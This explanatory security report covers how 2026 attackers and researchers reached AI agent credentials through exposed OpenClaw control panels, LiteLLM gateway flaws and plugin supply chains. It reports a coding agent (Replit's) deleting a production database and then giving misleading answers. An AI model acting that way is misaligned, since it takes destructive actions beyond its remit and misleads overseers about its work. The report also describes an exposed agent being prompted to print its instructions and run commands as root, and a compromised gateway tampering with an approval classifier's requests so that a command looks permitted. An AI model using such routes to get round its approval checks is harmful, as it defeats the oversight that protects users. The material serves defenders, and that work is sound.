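# Credential exposure and rogue agents through AI agent management interfaces and plugin supply chains

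## How AI agents hold credentials and where they can be reached

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. To work in someone's mailbox or code repository, an agent needs credentials, which are secrets that prove identity or grant access. These include passwords, login tokens and API keys, the long random strings that companies issue so that programs can use their services. During 2026, outsiders reached such credentials in two main ways. Some came in through management interfaces (the web panels and network ports people use to configure and command agents) that the owners had left open or badly protected. Others used the supply chain of plugins, skills and packages to deliver something the user had never approved, in an add-on or an update.

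### One agent and its keys

An agent on a developer's laptop might sort the developer's mail, send prompts to a model provider that bills by use, and open pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository) on GitHub. It might run under a gateway, a long-running process that passes messages between the user, the model and the tools and usually stores the credentials for all of them. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and command through chat apps, works this way.

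The key for the model provider is a static string that works until somebody revokes it, and anyone with a copy can spend the developer's money. For the mailbox, the agent has an OAuth token, which the mail service issued after the developer clicked through a consent page. The token lets a program use the account without the password, within a scope that might allow reading messages but not deleting them. The service often issues a short-lived access token together with a refresh token that the program can use to get new ones. The agent also has a GitHub token with rights over some or all of the developer's repositories. Services generally accept such tokens from whoever presents them, so anyone who copies one can do whatever its scope allows.

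The agent's credentials have to be stored somewhere on the laptop, and the simplest place is an ordinary file. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets. The configuration file there can hold the gateway's access token. One database holds the OAuth tokens for connected tools, another holds the logins for model providers, and the saved transcripts contain any passwords the user pasted into a chat. The recommended file permissions let only the owner's account read these files. This keeps out other users of the machine but not other programs the owner starts, which on a single-user laptop includes nearly every program.

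The usual alternative for API keys is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a process when it starts. By default, the process passes a copy to every program it starts, so if the agent runs a project's test suite, the test suite has the key too.

Credentials are better kept in a credential store such as the macOS Keychain, which encrypts its entries and can control which programs open them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the Keychain on a Mac, according to Anthropic's *Authentication*, but falls back to a file when the Keychain is locked, as it can be in a remote session. On Linux it always uses the file. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that after several remote tool servers were connected, the file also contained their access tokens in readable text. Anyone who read that file would therefore obtain credentials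 for several services. Even a good store offers limited protection, because the agent must hold the decrypted secret to use it.

### Inherited permissions

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explains that coding agents run commands with the same access as the signed-in user. Any process the agent starts normally inherits that access. On a developer's laptop, user-level access is already enough to reach the mail token, the GitHub token and the keys for cloud servers, so an attacker has little need to seek administrator rights, as they typically would after breaking into a weak account.

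Plugins inherit the same access. In August 2026 guidance for plugin maintainers, Red Hat finds that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with reduced rights. A plugin can contain a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as the start of every session. A hostile hook can read cloud credentials from environment variables each time it runs, and the operating system does not block it because the hook runs under the developer's account.

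Permissions can also leak from one agent to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that accidentally passes a powerful GitHub token along with a task to a less privileged agent that only coordinates work. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then have it make a private repository public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its authority for the wrong person.

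### What the management interface commands

The owner of an OpenClaw gateway can connect a mailbox, change the model or check what the agent did overnight through a web page called the Control UI. This page and a programming interface are served on a single port, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. The gateway requires a token or password by default. OpenClaw describes the shared token or password as giving "effectively all-or-nothing operator access", so anyone who presents it gets full operator rights, including administration and the pairing of new devices, even if they request narrower rights.

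An intruder in the panel can use the GitHub token without seeing it in clear text, because the agent will use it on command. The intruder's commands can also go well beyond mail and pull requests. In the standard setup for a single trusted owner, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host machine without an approval prompt, a default its developers describe as intentional. Unless the owner has tightened this default, anyone who controls the panel effectively controls the developer's account, including its stored credentials.

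Companies often run another kind of gateway between all their programs and several model providers. The gateway holds the providers' real keys and issues its own keys to the programs, and an administrator holds a master key that controls the rest. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how this concentration of keys can go wrong. A web server may mistakenly expose a configuration file containing the providers' addresses and keys, or someone may compromise a widely used gateway library and so place hostile code in the path of every request. The paper calls the risks of AI infrastructure "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence", and this describes most of what happened in 2026.

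### Local and public addresses

The address the gateway listens on determines whether a stranger can try passwords on the panel. Every computer has a loopback address, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which carries traffic only between programs on that machine. If a service listens only there, other people on the same Wi-Fi network can't connect to it directly. A service that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on every network interface the machine has. On a laptop at home, these connections come mostly from the household network, but on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, they can come from anywhere on the internet.

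According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway listens on loopback by default in an ordinary installation and on an exposed address in container images. The container default differs because a container runs a program in an isolated environment with its own loopback address, so a gateway that listened only there would be unreachable even from the computer running the container. OpenClaw will not start on a non-local address unless the owner has configured some form of authentication. However, Docker, the common container software, sends traffic for published ports along a path that the host's usual firewall rules do not fully cover, so a port may be open when its owner believes it is closed.

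Many owners want to reach the panel from elsewhere, so they put a reverse proxy in front of it. The proxy is a web server that accepts visitors' connections, often handles encryption and login, and passes each request on over its own connection. If the proxy and gateway run on the same machine, the proxy's requests all reach the gateway from the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. Gateways commonly apply looser checks to local connections. OpenClaw, for example, automatically approves a new browser that connects directly over loopback but requires explicit approval for one on the local network. A gateway that checked only the sender's address would treat every visitor who came through such a proxy as its owner.

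Proxies record the visitor's real address in a header, an extra line attached to the request. Anyone can write a header, so the gateway can rely on it only when it comes from a proxy that the owner has listed. OpenClaw therefore does not currently treat a request as local if it has forwarding headers and comes from an unlisted address. With token or password login, the gateway also rejects requests to its protected routes from an unlisted proxy on its own machine. The proxy has to overwrite the header rather than append to it, because appending would keep any false address that the visitor put there.

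### From repository to installed update

A hostile plugin can reach a developer's machine without an open port because the machine downloads it. Packages are the oldest form of such add-ons, and their maintainers keep the source code in a repository. An automated job called a build workflow, which usually runs on a hosting company's servers, turns the code into an archive and uploads it to a public registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The package manager on the developer's machine then picks a version, downloads it with everything it depends on, and installs them.

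Many packages include an install script, which the package manager runs during installation. Legitimate packages use it for tasks such as compiling a component for the local processor. The script runs with the installing user's permissions, and an agent may now start the installation. In tests presented in August 2025, NVIDIA researchers found that the coding agent Cursor refused to run a suspicious command from a GitHub issue but installed a Python package that a pull request had added. The package's code ran immediately.

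A skill is a packaged set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A plugin can bundle skills with hooks, other code and the addresses of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code's plugin registry is called a marketplace, and Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* defines it as a catalogue with version tracking and automatic updates. The catalogue need not contain the plugins themselves, because an entry can point to a git repository, a zip file, an npm package or a "command" source, where a command on the user's machine produces the files. Claude Code then copies the plugin into a local cache.

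Developers can usually see a list of what a plugin adds before installing it, though for a custom marketplace the list may be missing until the plugin is on the machine. Anthropic turns automatic updates on for most of its own marketplaces and off for third-party ones. When they are on, Claude Code replaces the copy on disk after a session starts, shows a notice, and loads the new version in the next session without asking again. Red Hat observes that users who "consented to an install" never agreed to each of the scripts and servers that the plugin may call.

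Pinning fixes an installation to one version or commit so that later changes are not included. The strictest pin names a commit hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a file. A version tag is weaker, because anyone with sufficient rights to the repository can move the tag to other code. Anthropic's documentation describes an optional field for a commit hash in catalogue entries, and Anthropic pins every plugin in its community marketplace to one commit, so Red Hat's statement that Claude Code plugins have no version pinning at all is too strong. But whoever maintains the catalogue controls that pin, and without it the user gets whatever the source contains at the time.

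Pinning a plugin keeps its files unchanged, so a copy that was malicious when pinned stays malicious, and pinning also holds back security fixes. Pinning doesn't control anything outside those files. For example, a plugin may contain the fixed address of an MCP server, and the server's operator can change what the server returns without any commit for a reviewer to read.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a release. Without one, a registry can verify only that the uploader had a valid publishing credential, so it can't distinguish the maintainer from someone who stole that credential. Trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI offer, replaces the long-lived credential with a short-lived token for one repository's workflow. Sigstore, an open-source signing project that both registries support, adds a signature and an entry in a public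 log. Users can then check that a release came from the project's own workflow. An archive that a thief uploaded by hand would fail this check, but a release containing hostile code that an attacker got merged into the repository would pass. The check also protects users only if a person or program runs it before installation.

### Rogue, unmanaged and misbehaving agents

From here on, "rogue agent" means an agent that somebody installed or runs without authorisation from the user or organisation whose permissions it holds, however it behaves. For example, an update of the coding assistant Cline put a second agent on developers' machines in 2026. That agent was rogue as soon as it was installed, whether or not it went on to do anything.

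An unmanaged agent is one that staff set up without the IT department's knowledge. It may be useful and harmless, but IT cannot patch it or revoke its tokens when the employee who set it up leaves. Where company policy forbids such tools, an unmanaged agent is harder to distinguish from a rogue one. A workable test is whether the person whose account the agent runs under chose to have it there.

Both differ from an authorised agent whose model does damage without anyone breaking in or planting anything. The standard example is the agent from Replit, a coding platform. In Sotiropoulos's account, it invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

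Security writers often call that third sort of agent rogue as well, largely because of one influential list. In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published its ten main risks for agentic applications, the tenth of which, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces it with the words "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and cites Replit. Microsoft's summary covers both agents that drift and agents that someone has compromised. This usage is broader than the narrow sense because it includes properly installed agents that go wrong for any reason. Its emphasis also differs. Snyk's training lesson on ASI10, *Rogue agents*, defines the risk as the loss of reliable behaviour after drift begins and explicitly excludes the intrusion that may have caused the drift.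 Trend Micro's 2024 classification had a separate class for "malicious" rogue AI, which an attacker installs on someone else's system. That class is close to the meaning used here.

Planting an agent through a bad update falls primarily under ASI04 on OWASP's list, which covers compromised plugins, registries and update channels. The planted agent's use of its host's tokens falls under ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. Defenders who read only the "Rogue Agents" entry will learn a good deal about drift but little about how an unauthorized agent gets onto a laptop.

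## OpenClaw control panels left open to the internet

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 at Anthropic's request. Within about a week, it was renamed OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found six spellings of the name in the project's Git history, beginning with Warelay. All six refer to the same program, a point some security reports from early 2026 miss.

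OpenClaw works with email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery, and it spread quickly. According to Enterprise Security Tech, influencers rushed out setup guides while developers rented cloud servers to keep their assistant available from anywhere. Many owners set up this remote access in ways that let anyone reach the agent.

### What the panel gives away

The Control UI, OpenClaw's web panel, lets a user give the agent orders in a chat window and view its configuration file. The programming interface behind the panel answers many more requests. Fogel and Cohen (2026), writing for the security company Pillar in *Caught in the Wild*, found requests in the source code that return lists of the paired devices, the messaging channels and the other machines connected to the gateway, as well as the full text of past conversations.

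A single request returns the entire configuration. In January this included the API keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, the gateway's own token or password, and the bot tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, all in plain text. Fogel and Cohen traced the code back to its first version and found that it had never redacted these secrets. The developers had assumed that anyone logged in could be trusted with them. That is defensible for a program with one owner, but it makes the login the only protection for every credential the agent holds.

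### How a stranger came to look local

Published accounts disagree on whether OpenClaw listened on a public address by default. The project's code and documentation show that an ordinary installation did not expose its panel to the internet until somebody changed something. In the code of 26 January, the command that audits an owner's settings uses loopback as the default if the owner has not chosen a setting. OpenClaw's October documentation still lists loopback as the default for regular hosts. The exposed default for containers does not appear in the January code.

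The login had a weaker default. Until 26 January, a gateway let in anyone who could connect if its owner had set neither a token nor a password. While the gateway listened only on loopback, only programs on the same machine could connect, so an owner could run it for weeks without noticing that it required no login.

Some owners put a reverse proxy, typically the web server nginx or Caddy, in front of the OpenClaw gateway. The proxy's connections came from 127.0.0.1, so the gateway treated every outside visitor as local. OpenClaw already had a setting for listing trusted proxies, but the list was empty by default, and unless the owner filled it in, the gateway ignored the header containing the visitor's real address. The gateway also automatically approved new devices that appeared to be local. A stranger who opened the proxy's web address could therefore get a working, approved session.

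Jamieson O'Reilly (user name orlyjamie), the security researcher who reported the problem, wrote the fix with Steinberger. The project adopted it on 26 January as *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. The change introduced OpenClaw's current check for unlisted proxies and made a gateway without any login refuse connections from such proxies. Its test sends the gateway a request over loopback with an outside address in the header and checks that the gateway rejects it.

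The commit message describes the old behaviour as "potentially bypassing authentication", and the new code refuses proxied visitors outright only where no login exists. This suggests that a gateway with a password probably still required it and skipped only the device approval step. The fully open panels would then be those with a proxy and no password.

The changelog in Clawdbot's *fix: tighten security audit for loopback auth* lists the fix under version 2026.1.24-3. On the same day, the developers required a login by default and removed the option to run without one. The October documentation has rules for gateways with authentication switched off, so that option has since returned in some form.

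### What O'Reilly found

On 25 January O'Reilly, of the security firm Dvuln, searched for OpenClaw panels with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated the case two weeks later and put the number of exposed panels at "hundreds".

The panels displayed the configuration file, so O'Reilly could read credentials without breaking anything. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's case study, lists Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack OAuth credentials and Signal device-linking addresses found across the machines. A device-linking address can attach another device to someone's Signal account, so whoever holds one may be able to read and send messages as that person.

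O'Reilly then used the chat window to ask the agent for the file containing its standing instructions. The agent could not distinguish O'Reilly from its owner, so it printed the contents. The agent also runs programs on request, and by prompting it to use its skills, O'Reilly obtained root access (full administrator rights) inside the container where it was running. This last step required no software bug, because the agent is designed to carry out typed requests.

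MITRE classes the case as an exercise. Its description of stolen conversation histories and messages sent in the owner's name refers to what O'Reilly could have done with the tokens.

O'Reilly's search also gives the best available indication of how many of these panels had no protection. According to the blog HackingPassion, the search returned more than 1,800 panels, of which eight were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between. This account is second-hand, and its total is well above MITRE's "hundreds". If the breakdown is roughly right, only a very small share of the panels that a scanner could find were open to anyone. The large middle group is harder to interpret, but it may include panels that kept out casual visitors and could still be entered by someone who knew about the proxy error.

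Attackers were also looking for exposed gateways. Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated a gateway and recorded what visitors tried, and the first probes arrived within minutes. In one session, the visitor checked that the gateway was genuine, listed its agents and conversations, and asked for the configuration. Other visitors claimed to use an older version of the protocol, apparently to find gateways that still lacked the January fixes.

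But a single address sent 67% of the traffic, so one person may have been responsible for much of it. Some visitors tried to run commands through a function that OpenClaw does not have. Fogel and Cohen think these visitors were reusing an attack on a different product, which would have failed against a real gateway. The decoy held no real keys and could record only attempts.

### How many panels were reachable

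In early 2026, several companies used scans to count the OpenClaw panels reachable from the internet. The certification company AI CERTs collected three counts from late January. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* tracked the program's growth from about 1,000 instances to more than 21,000 in under a week. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* gives the date of the higher figure. For *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), the security company Hunt.io searched its scan records for the panel's page title.

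Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a total for nearly two weeks of observation, so a gateway that ran for one afternoon could count as much as one that ran the whole time. SecurityScorecard's first February count, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, separates instances from the addresses they run on. The last two figures in the table are the least certain because they come from an article reposted on longform.social.

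| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Method | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Shodan, searched by O'Reilly and Luis Catacora | Label on the panel's page | About 1,009 | AI CERTs |
| 26 January | Knostic | Follow-up sweep | About 1,862 | AI CERTs |
| Late January | SOCRadar | Count of hosts | 900 | AI CERTs |
| 31 January | Censys | Internet-wide scan | Over 21,000 | eSecurity Planet |
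| 3 February | Hunt.io | Page titles in its scan records | About 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Long-term scans and daily probes | Over 30,000 | Bitsight |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Instances, with their addresses counted separately | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances at the peak | 135,000 | longform.social |
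| 31 March | Censys | Characteristic responses of the application | 63,070 | longform.social |

The reposted article compares the last two figures and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks. Those figures come from different companies with different methods, so the drop may not be real. Censys's own two figures show a threefold rise between the end of January and the end of March, although its method may have changed in between.

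Adding counts from different scanners is no better, because each scanner covers more or less the whole internet and they mostly find the same machines. Adding Shodan's results to those of ZoomEye, a similar Chinese search engine, would count a great many gateways twice. Even one scanner can list the same gateway twice if it answers on two ports, and cloud customers often give up an address that someone else then takes over. The totals can also include decoys like Pillar's.

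None of the totals is a count of unprotected panels. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes gateways that are reachable on a public address, those that a scanner can recognise by their response, and those that let a visitor in without valid credentials. A panel with a strong password belongs to the first two groups, because a scanner can recognise its login page. AI CERTs' description of the 1,009 panels as lacking any password prompt is therefore doubtful, since HackingPassion puts the number of completely open ones at eight. SecurityScorecard's finding that 549 exposed instances were linked to earlier breaches does not establish that OpenClaw was involved in those breaches, because a server may have been breached long before anyone installed OpenClaw on it.

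Hunt.io's data help explain how the panels became public. Of the instances it found, 47% responded on OpenClaw's default port, while 30% and 19% responded on the two standard web ports, where a reverse proxy would normally sit. The proxy error is unlikely to explain the first group. Most of those gateways were probably reachable directly, because the owner had chosen a public address or container software had published the port. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, 98.6% belonged to hosting companies, so nearly all the instances were on rented servers rather than laptops accidentally exposed to the internet.

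The panels' page titles read "Clawdbot", "Moltbot" or "OpenClaw", which are successive names for one program. Hunt.io took them for competing versions and concluded from Clawdbot's 69% share that it was the best maintained. More likely, over two-thirds of the owners had not updated a week after the renaming.

Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* found 24,478 OpenClaw servers through Shodan. Besides their control panels, about 15% exposed mDNS, which devices use to announce themselves on a local network. In its most detailed setting, OpenClaw's mDNS broadcast includes the installation folder's path, which usually contains the owner's user name, and the port for remote logins. The current default omits both.

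### A flaw that needed no open panel

Keeping the gateway on loopback stops other computers from connecting to it, but the owner's browser runs on the same machine, and scripts from any website the owner visits can open connections to local services. CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in every OpenClaw version before 2026.1.29, let attackers use this route to get into gateways that had never been public.

The official advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), explains the cause. The link that opens the Control UI can include the address of the gateway to connect to. The page did not check this address. It connected as soon as it loaded and sent the access token stored from an earlier login. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting the owner to click a link that named the attacker's server, or to visit a malicious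 site that used the same trick.

A remote attacker could use a stolen token even though the gateway was on loopback, because the attacker's page was open in the victim's browser and the browser could reach the gateway. Through the browser, the attacker could log in with the token, change the settings that confine the agent and run commands on the machine. According to MITRE, the attacker could also turn off requests for user confirmation and escape the sandbox, all within milliseconds of the click. The sandbox gave little protection because the same token controlled its settings.

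Anyone who had logged in to the panel from a browser was at risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 fixed it by asking the user to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects.

Hunt.io describes CVE-2026-25253 differently, as a backup function that gave the stored keys to anyone who could reach the gateway over the network. This contradicts both the advisory and *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. A gateway on loopback needed the update just as much as a public one, whereas taking the panel off the internet would have solved the problem if Hunt.io were right. Hunt.io's total of 17,500 "vulnerable" instances counts those that were publicly reachable, but the flaw did not require public reachability.

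The ClawJacked flaw followed a month later and did not require a stolen token. According to Privacy Guides' *"ClawJacked" Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Take Control of OpenClaw* (2026), a malicious website could connect to the gateway through the visitor's browser and guess the password hundreds of times a second, because the limit on failed attempts did not apply to local connections. Once a guess succeeded, the gateway approved the new device without asking the owner. This attack works against a short password that a person made up, but it would not succeed against the long random token that OpenClaw's setup now generates.

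OpenClaw now limits failed logins from web pages even on loopback, with a separate count for each website. For other local programs, it only delays the reply to a wrong guess, so that nobody can lock the owner out of the machine. According to the documentation, this delay will not stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once.

### The same assumption in other places

The January fix corrected one place where the code treated a local connection as the owner's, but others were found over the following months. An optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which links the agent to Apple's iMessage, accepted incoming events from any loopback address without checking the configured password. Behind a reverse proxy, this let a stranger send the agent fake messages. NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* lists 2026.2.12 as the first safe version. At the end of March, the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*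 announced a more general change for gateways that leave the login to a proxy. Programs connecting directly from the same machine, which previously needed no token, would have to present the configured one.

In April the developers fixed a flaw in the control panel. Until then, a login did not keep all of a public panel's configuration private, because anyone who could reach the gateway could read the settings that the Control UI loads when it starts. OSV's *OpenClaw's Gateway Control UI bootstrap config required Gateway auth* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists 2026.4.22 as the fixed version.

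In July, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) reported a flaw affecting owners who let a proxy on the same machine check a visitor's identity and pass the name to the gateway in a header. Another program on that machine could contact the gateway directly and write the header itself, and the gateway could treat that program as the proxy. This was the reverse of the January problem, in which the gateway had treated a proxy as a local user.

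OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, still stores secrets unencrypted on disk, so anyone who copies the file can read the credentials. Its sandbox is also still off by default. An audit by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in choosing which network address its own NemoClaw should listen on.

### Careless owners or careless defaults

The maintainers hold that owners exposed their own systems. OpenClaw's security page describes "conservative defaults" and calls the exceptions, such as the exposed address in containers, deliberate and documented. The *Gateway exposure runbook* treats a gateway on the public internet as a rare, high-risk setup that needs a proxy with its own login, encryption, limits on repeated attempts and a sandbox for most sessions. For private remote access, it recommends an encrypted tunnel that leaves the gateway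 on loopback. Steinberger had also said early on that the program was unfinished and that most non-technical people should not install it.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), SecurityScorecard takes the opposite view, counting weak authentication, unsafe defaults and exposed management interfaces among the old failures that autonomous agents now make worse. Bitdefender, whose view falls between the two, called the affair a classic misconfiguration on 27 January but thought the open panels showed how fragile defaults can become at scale.

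The maintainers are right about the network address, at least for ordinary installations. An owner who opens the default port of a rented server to the internet has chosen to do so, even if a setup guide suggested it. But other defaults were also involved. The program required no password unless the owner set one, and it treated every visitor who came through a proxy as local unless the owner filled in a list. Putting a web server in front of a local service is routine, and an owner who did so would have noticed nothing wrong, because the panel opened and worked.

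These owners could not easily have known better. The project's security guide had no instructions on reverse proxies until 26 January, when O'Reilly and Steinberger added a section on them in the same change that fixed the code. That change also made the audit command warn about an empty proxy list.

The fixes support the critics, because better documentation would have been enough if careless owners had been the whole problem. Instead, the developers made the login compulsory by default and stopped treating unidentified proxy traffic as local. Both changes work even if the owner reads nothing, but only once the owner installs the update. Judging by the page titles Hunt.io collected in early February, most owners of public panels had not installed it.

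## LiteLLM gateways and the keys they store

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, can hold a whole organisation's credentials, whereas an OpenClaw gateway usually holds one owner's. Programs and agents send LiteLLM requests in OpenAI's API format, and it forwards them to any of more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) cites data from the security company Wiz showing LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. That share may include projects that use it only as a programming library, not as a shared gateway.

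### Virtual keys and the master key

LiteLLM issues virtual keys to staff, teams and agents. These keys work only at the gateway that issued them. When an agent sends a request with one, LiteLLM looks up the key's user or team in a database, applies the key's limits and forwards the request using the provider's real key, which the agent never receives.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes the roles associated with these keys. An ordinary user can call models and create or delete their own virtual keys. An organisation administrator manages one organisation, and a proxy administrator controls the whole gateway. The master key gives its holder the proxy administrator's rights.

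Provider keys in the configuration file or environment variables are in plain text. LiteLLM encrypts the ones in its database, but the "salt key" that decrypts them is on the same server, along with the master key and the database password. If the gateway connects agents to MCP servers, it holds OAuth tokens and API keys for those servers too.

### What a thief gets with each key

Suppose a company has 200 developers and accounts with three model providers. It gives each developer's coding agent a virtual key limited to two models and $50 of spending a month. One developer accidentally publishes a key.

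Whoever finds the key can use those two models until the $50 runs out or an administrator revokes the key. They can also use any tools the company has opened to it. LiteLLM does not tie a key to a network address by default (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*), so the key works from any machine that can reach the gateway. If only the company's network can reach the gateway, an outsider cannot use the key, whereas a leaked provider key works from anywhere. The administrator can revoke the key and check whether the thief used it to create others, without disrupting the other 199 developers.

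If the developer publishes the master key, anyone who finds it can issue new keys without the $50 limit, change the gateway's configuration and read logs that may contain prompts. Obsidian Security advises owners to treat administrator rights as access to the server itself, and the server holds the keys for all three providers. A thief who copies those keys can use the providers directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets. The company has to replace the three provider keys, the master key, the database password, the tokens for connected tools and probably all 200 virtual keys.

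Developers' laptops are also at risk. Obsidian Security's researchers took over a test gateway and altered a model's replies on their way to Claude Code. After the developer typed only "hello", the agent received a command that the model had never produced and ran it on the developer's machine. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a classifier approves each action instead of the developer. The classifier's requests went through the same gateway, so the researchers altered those too and made the command look permitted. Obsidian Security does not report any use of this attack outside its test, but the test shows that someone who controls a gateway can also control every agent behind it.

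### Flaws that let strangers in

Strangers could get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw. Shriki tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, and 9.6% of them, about 295, accepted the default master key or required no login. At the time, a gateway with no login configured gave every visitor administrator rights.

CVE-2026-42208, the flaw that attackers were quickest to exploit, was in LiteLLM's login check. LiteLLM verifies a key by looking it up in the database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted the visitor's text directly into the database query, so a visitor could send a "key" that contained further database commands, an attack called SQL injection. The attacker did not need a valid key because the attack worked before LiteLLM had finished checking it.

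LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory on 20 April 2026. GitHub's global advisory database, which feeds many automatic warning tools, added it on 24 April. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, recorded the first attack 36 hours and seven minutes later. Attackers who watched LiteLLM's own page had more than five days between the advisory's publication and that attack.

The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment variables, and ignored the tables of users and teams. When one query failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation of the table name. Clark infers that the attacker had read the database's published structure or had help from a language model. The traffic Clark saw included no later attempt to use a stolen key, and Clark reports no confirmed compromise. LiteLLM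 encrypts the provider credentials, so they might have been useless on their own, but the environment variables could have included the decryption key.

On 8 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it. NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces the entry.

Initially, only insiders could exploit CVE-2026-42271. LiteLLM lets an administrator test an MCP server before saving it. If the server will run on the gateway's own machine, its configuration includes the command that starts it, and the test runs that command. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, explains that the two test endpoints required a valid key but did not check whose it was. Anyone with an ordinary virtual key could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine.

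In April LiteLLM told users that outsiders could not exploit a closely related flaw in these endpoints, because the endpoints required a login. On 1 June the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed a way to bypass the login, described in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*. LiteLLM runs on the web framework Starlette. Up to version 1.0.0, Starlette reconstructed a request's address partly from the Host header, in which the visitor names the site they want. With a malformed header, a visitor could make the login check examine one address while the gateway served another. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* lists Starlette 1.0.1, which validates the header, as the fix.

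CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue on 8 June, confirming attacks on the test endpoints. The attackers may have used either the Starlette flaw or ordinary keys they already had.

LiteLLM 1.83.7 was safe from attacks on the test endpoints, but its login check relied on the same reconstructed address. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026) lists every version before 1.84.0 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-49468, a login bypass on other management routes. Most deployments escaped the bypass because something in front of the gateway rejected unexpected Host headers. A reverse proxy could do this if it accepted only listed site names, although reverse proxies had made outside visitors to OpenClaw look local. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49468* recorded no exploitation as of 23 June.

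Version 1.84.0 also fixed CVE-2026-59822, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822*. Some users reach MCP tools with OAuth tokens from services such as GitHub. LiteLLM cannot verify these tokens itself, so its MCP endpoint let unrecognised tokens through for the other service to check. This opened a session for anyone who sent a made-up token, and they could then use any tool the organisation had opened to all keys. If those tools included a database tool, they could run queries. Shriki confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways and saw attackers try it on Wiz's honeypots, and CISA has listed it as exploited.

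Torres (2026), in *LiteLLM LiteLLM*, reports that the company VulnCheck listed another command flaw, CVE-2026-136535, as exploited on 26 November, though CISA had not. CVE-2026-145672, which lets a visitor read files on the server without a login, followed on 6 December. OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) rates it at maximum severity and reports no known attacks as of that day.

### From an ordinary account to the server

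Obsidian Security's attack chain combines three flaws and starts with someone who already has an ordinary account, such as an employee or a thief with an employee's key.

A virtual key can include a list of permitted requests, which is meant to restrict what the key can do. But LiteLLM allowed requests on the list even when the user's role did not permit them, and it let ordinary users list any request. A user could therefore create a key that gave them access to administrators' functions (CVE-2026-47101). One of those functions, which updates user records, checked that users were editing their own record but not which fields they changed, so a user could change their own role to administrator (CVE-2026-47102).

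The last step uses guardrails, the checks that LiteLLM runs on requests and responses. Administrators can write their own in Python, and LiteLLM was supposed to confine this code to a sandbox. But the sandbox left Python's built-in functions available, so the code could use them to run commands on the server (CVE-2026-40217). The security firm X41 D-Sec had independently found another way to escape the sandbox.

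Obsidian Security reported all three flaws on 19 February. Five days later BerriAI merged a patch that restricted custom guardrails to administrators, so an attacker had to gain that role before running code. Obsidian Security then heard nothing for weeks, and the last fixes came in version 1.83.14 on 25 April. The first flaw took three changes to fix because every function that created or edited a key had the same gap.

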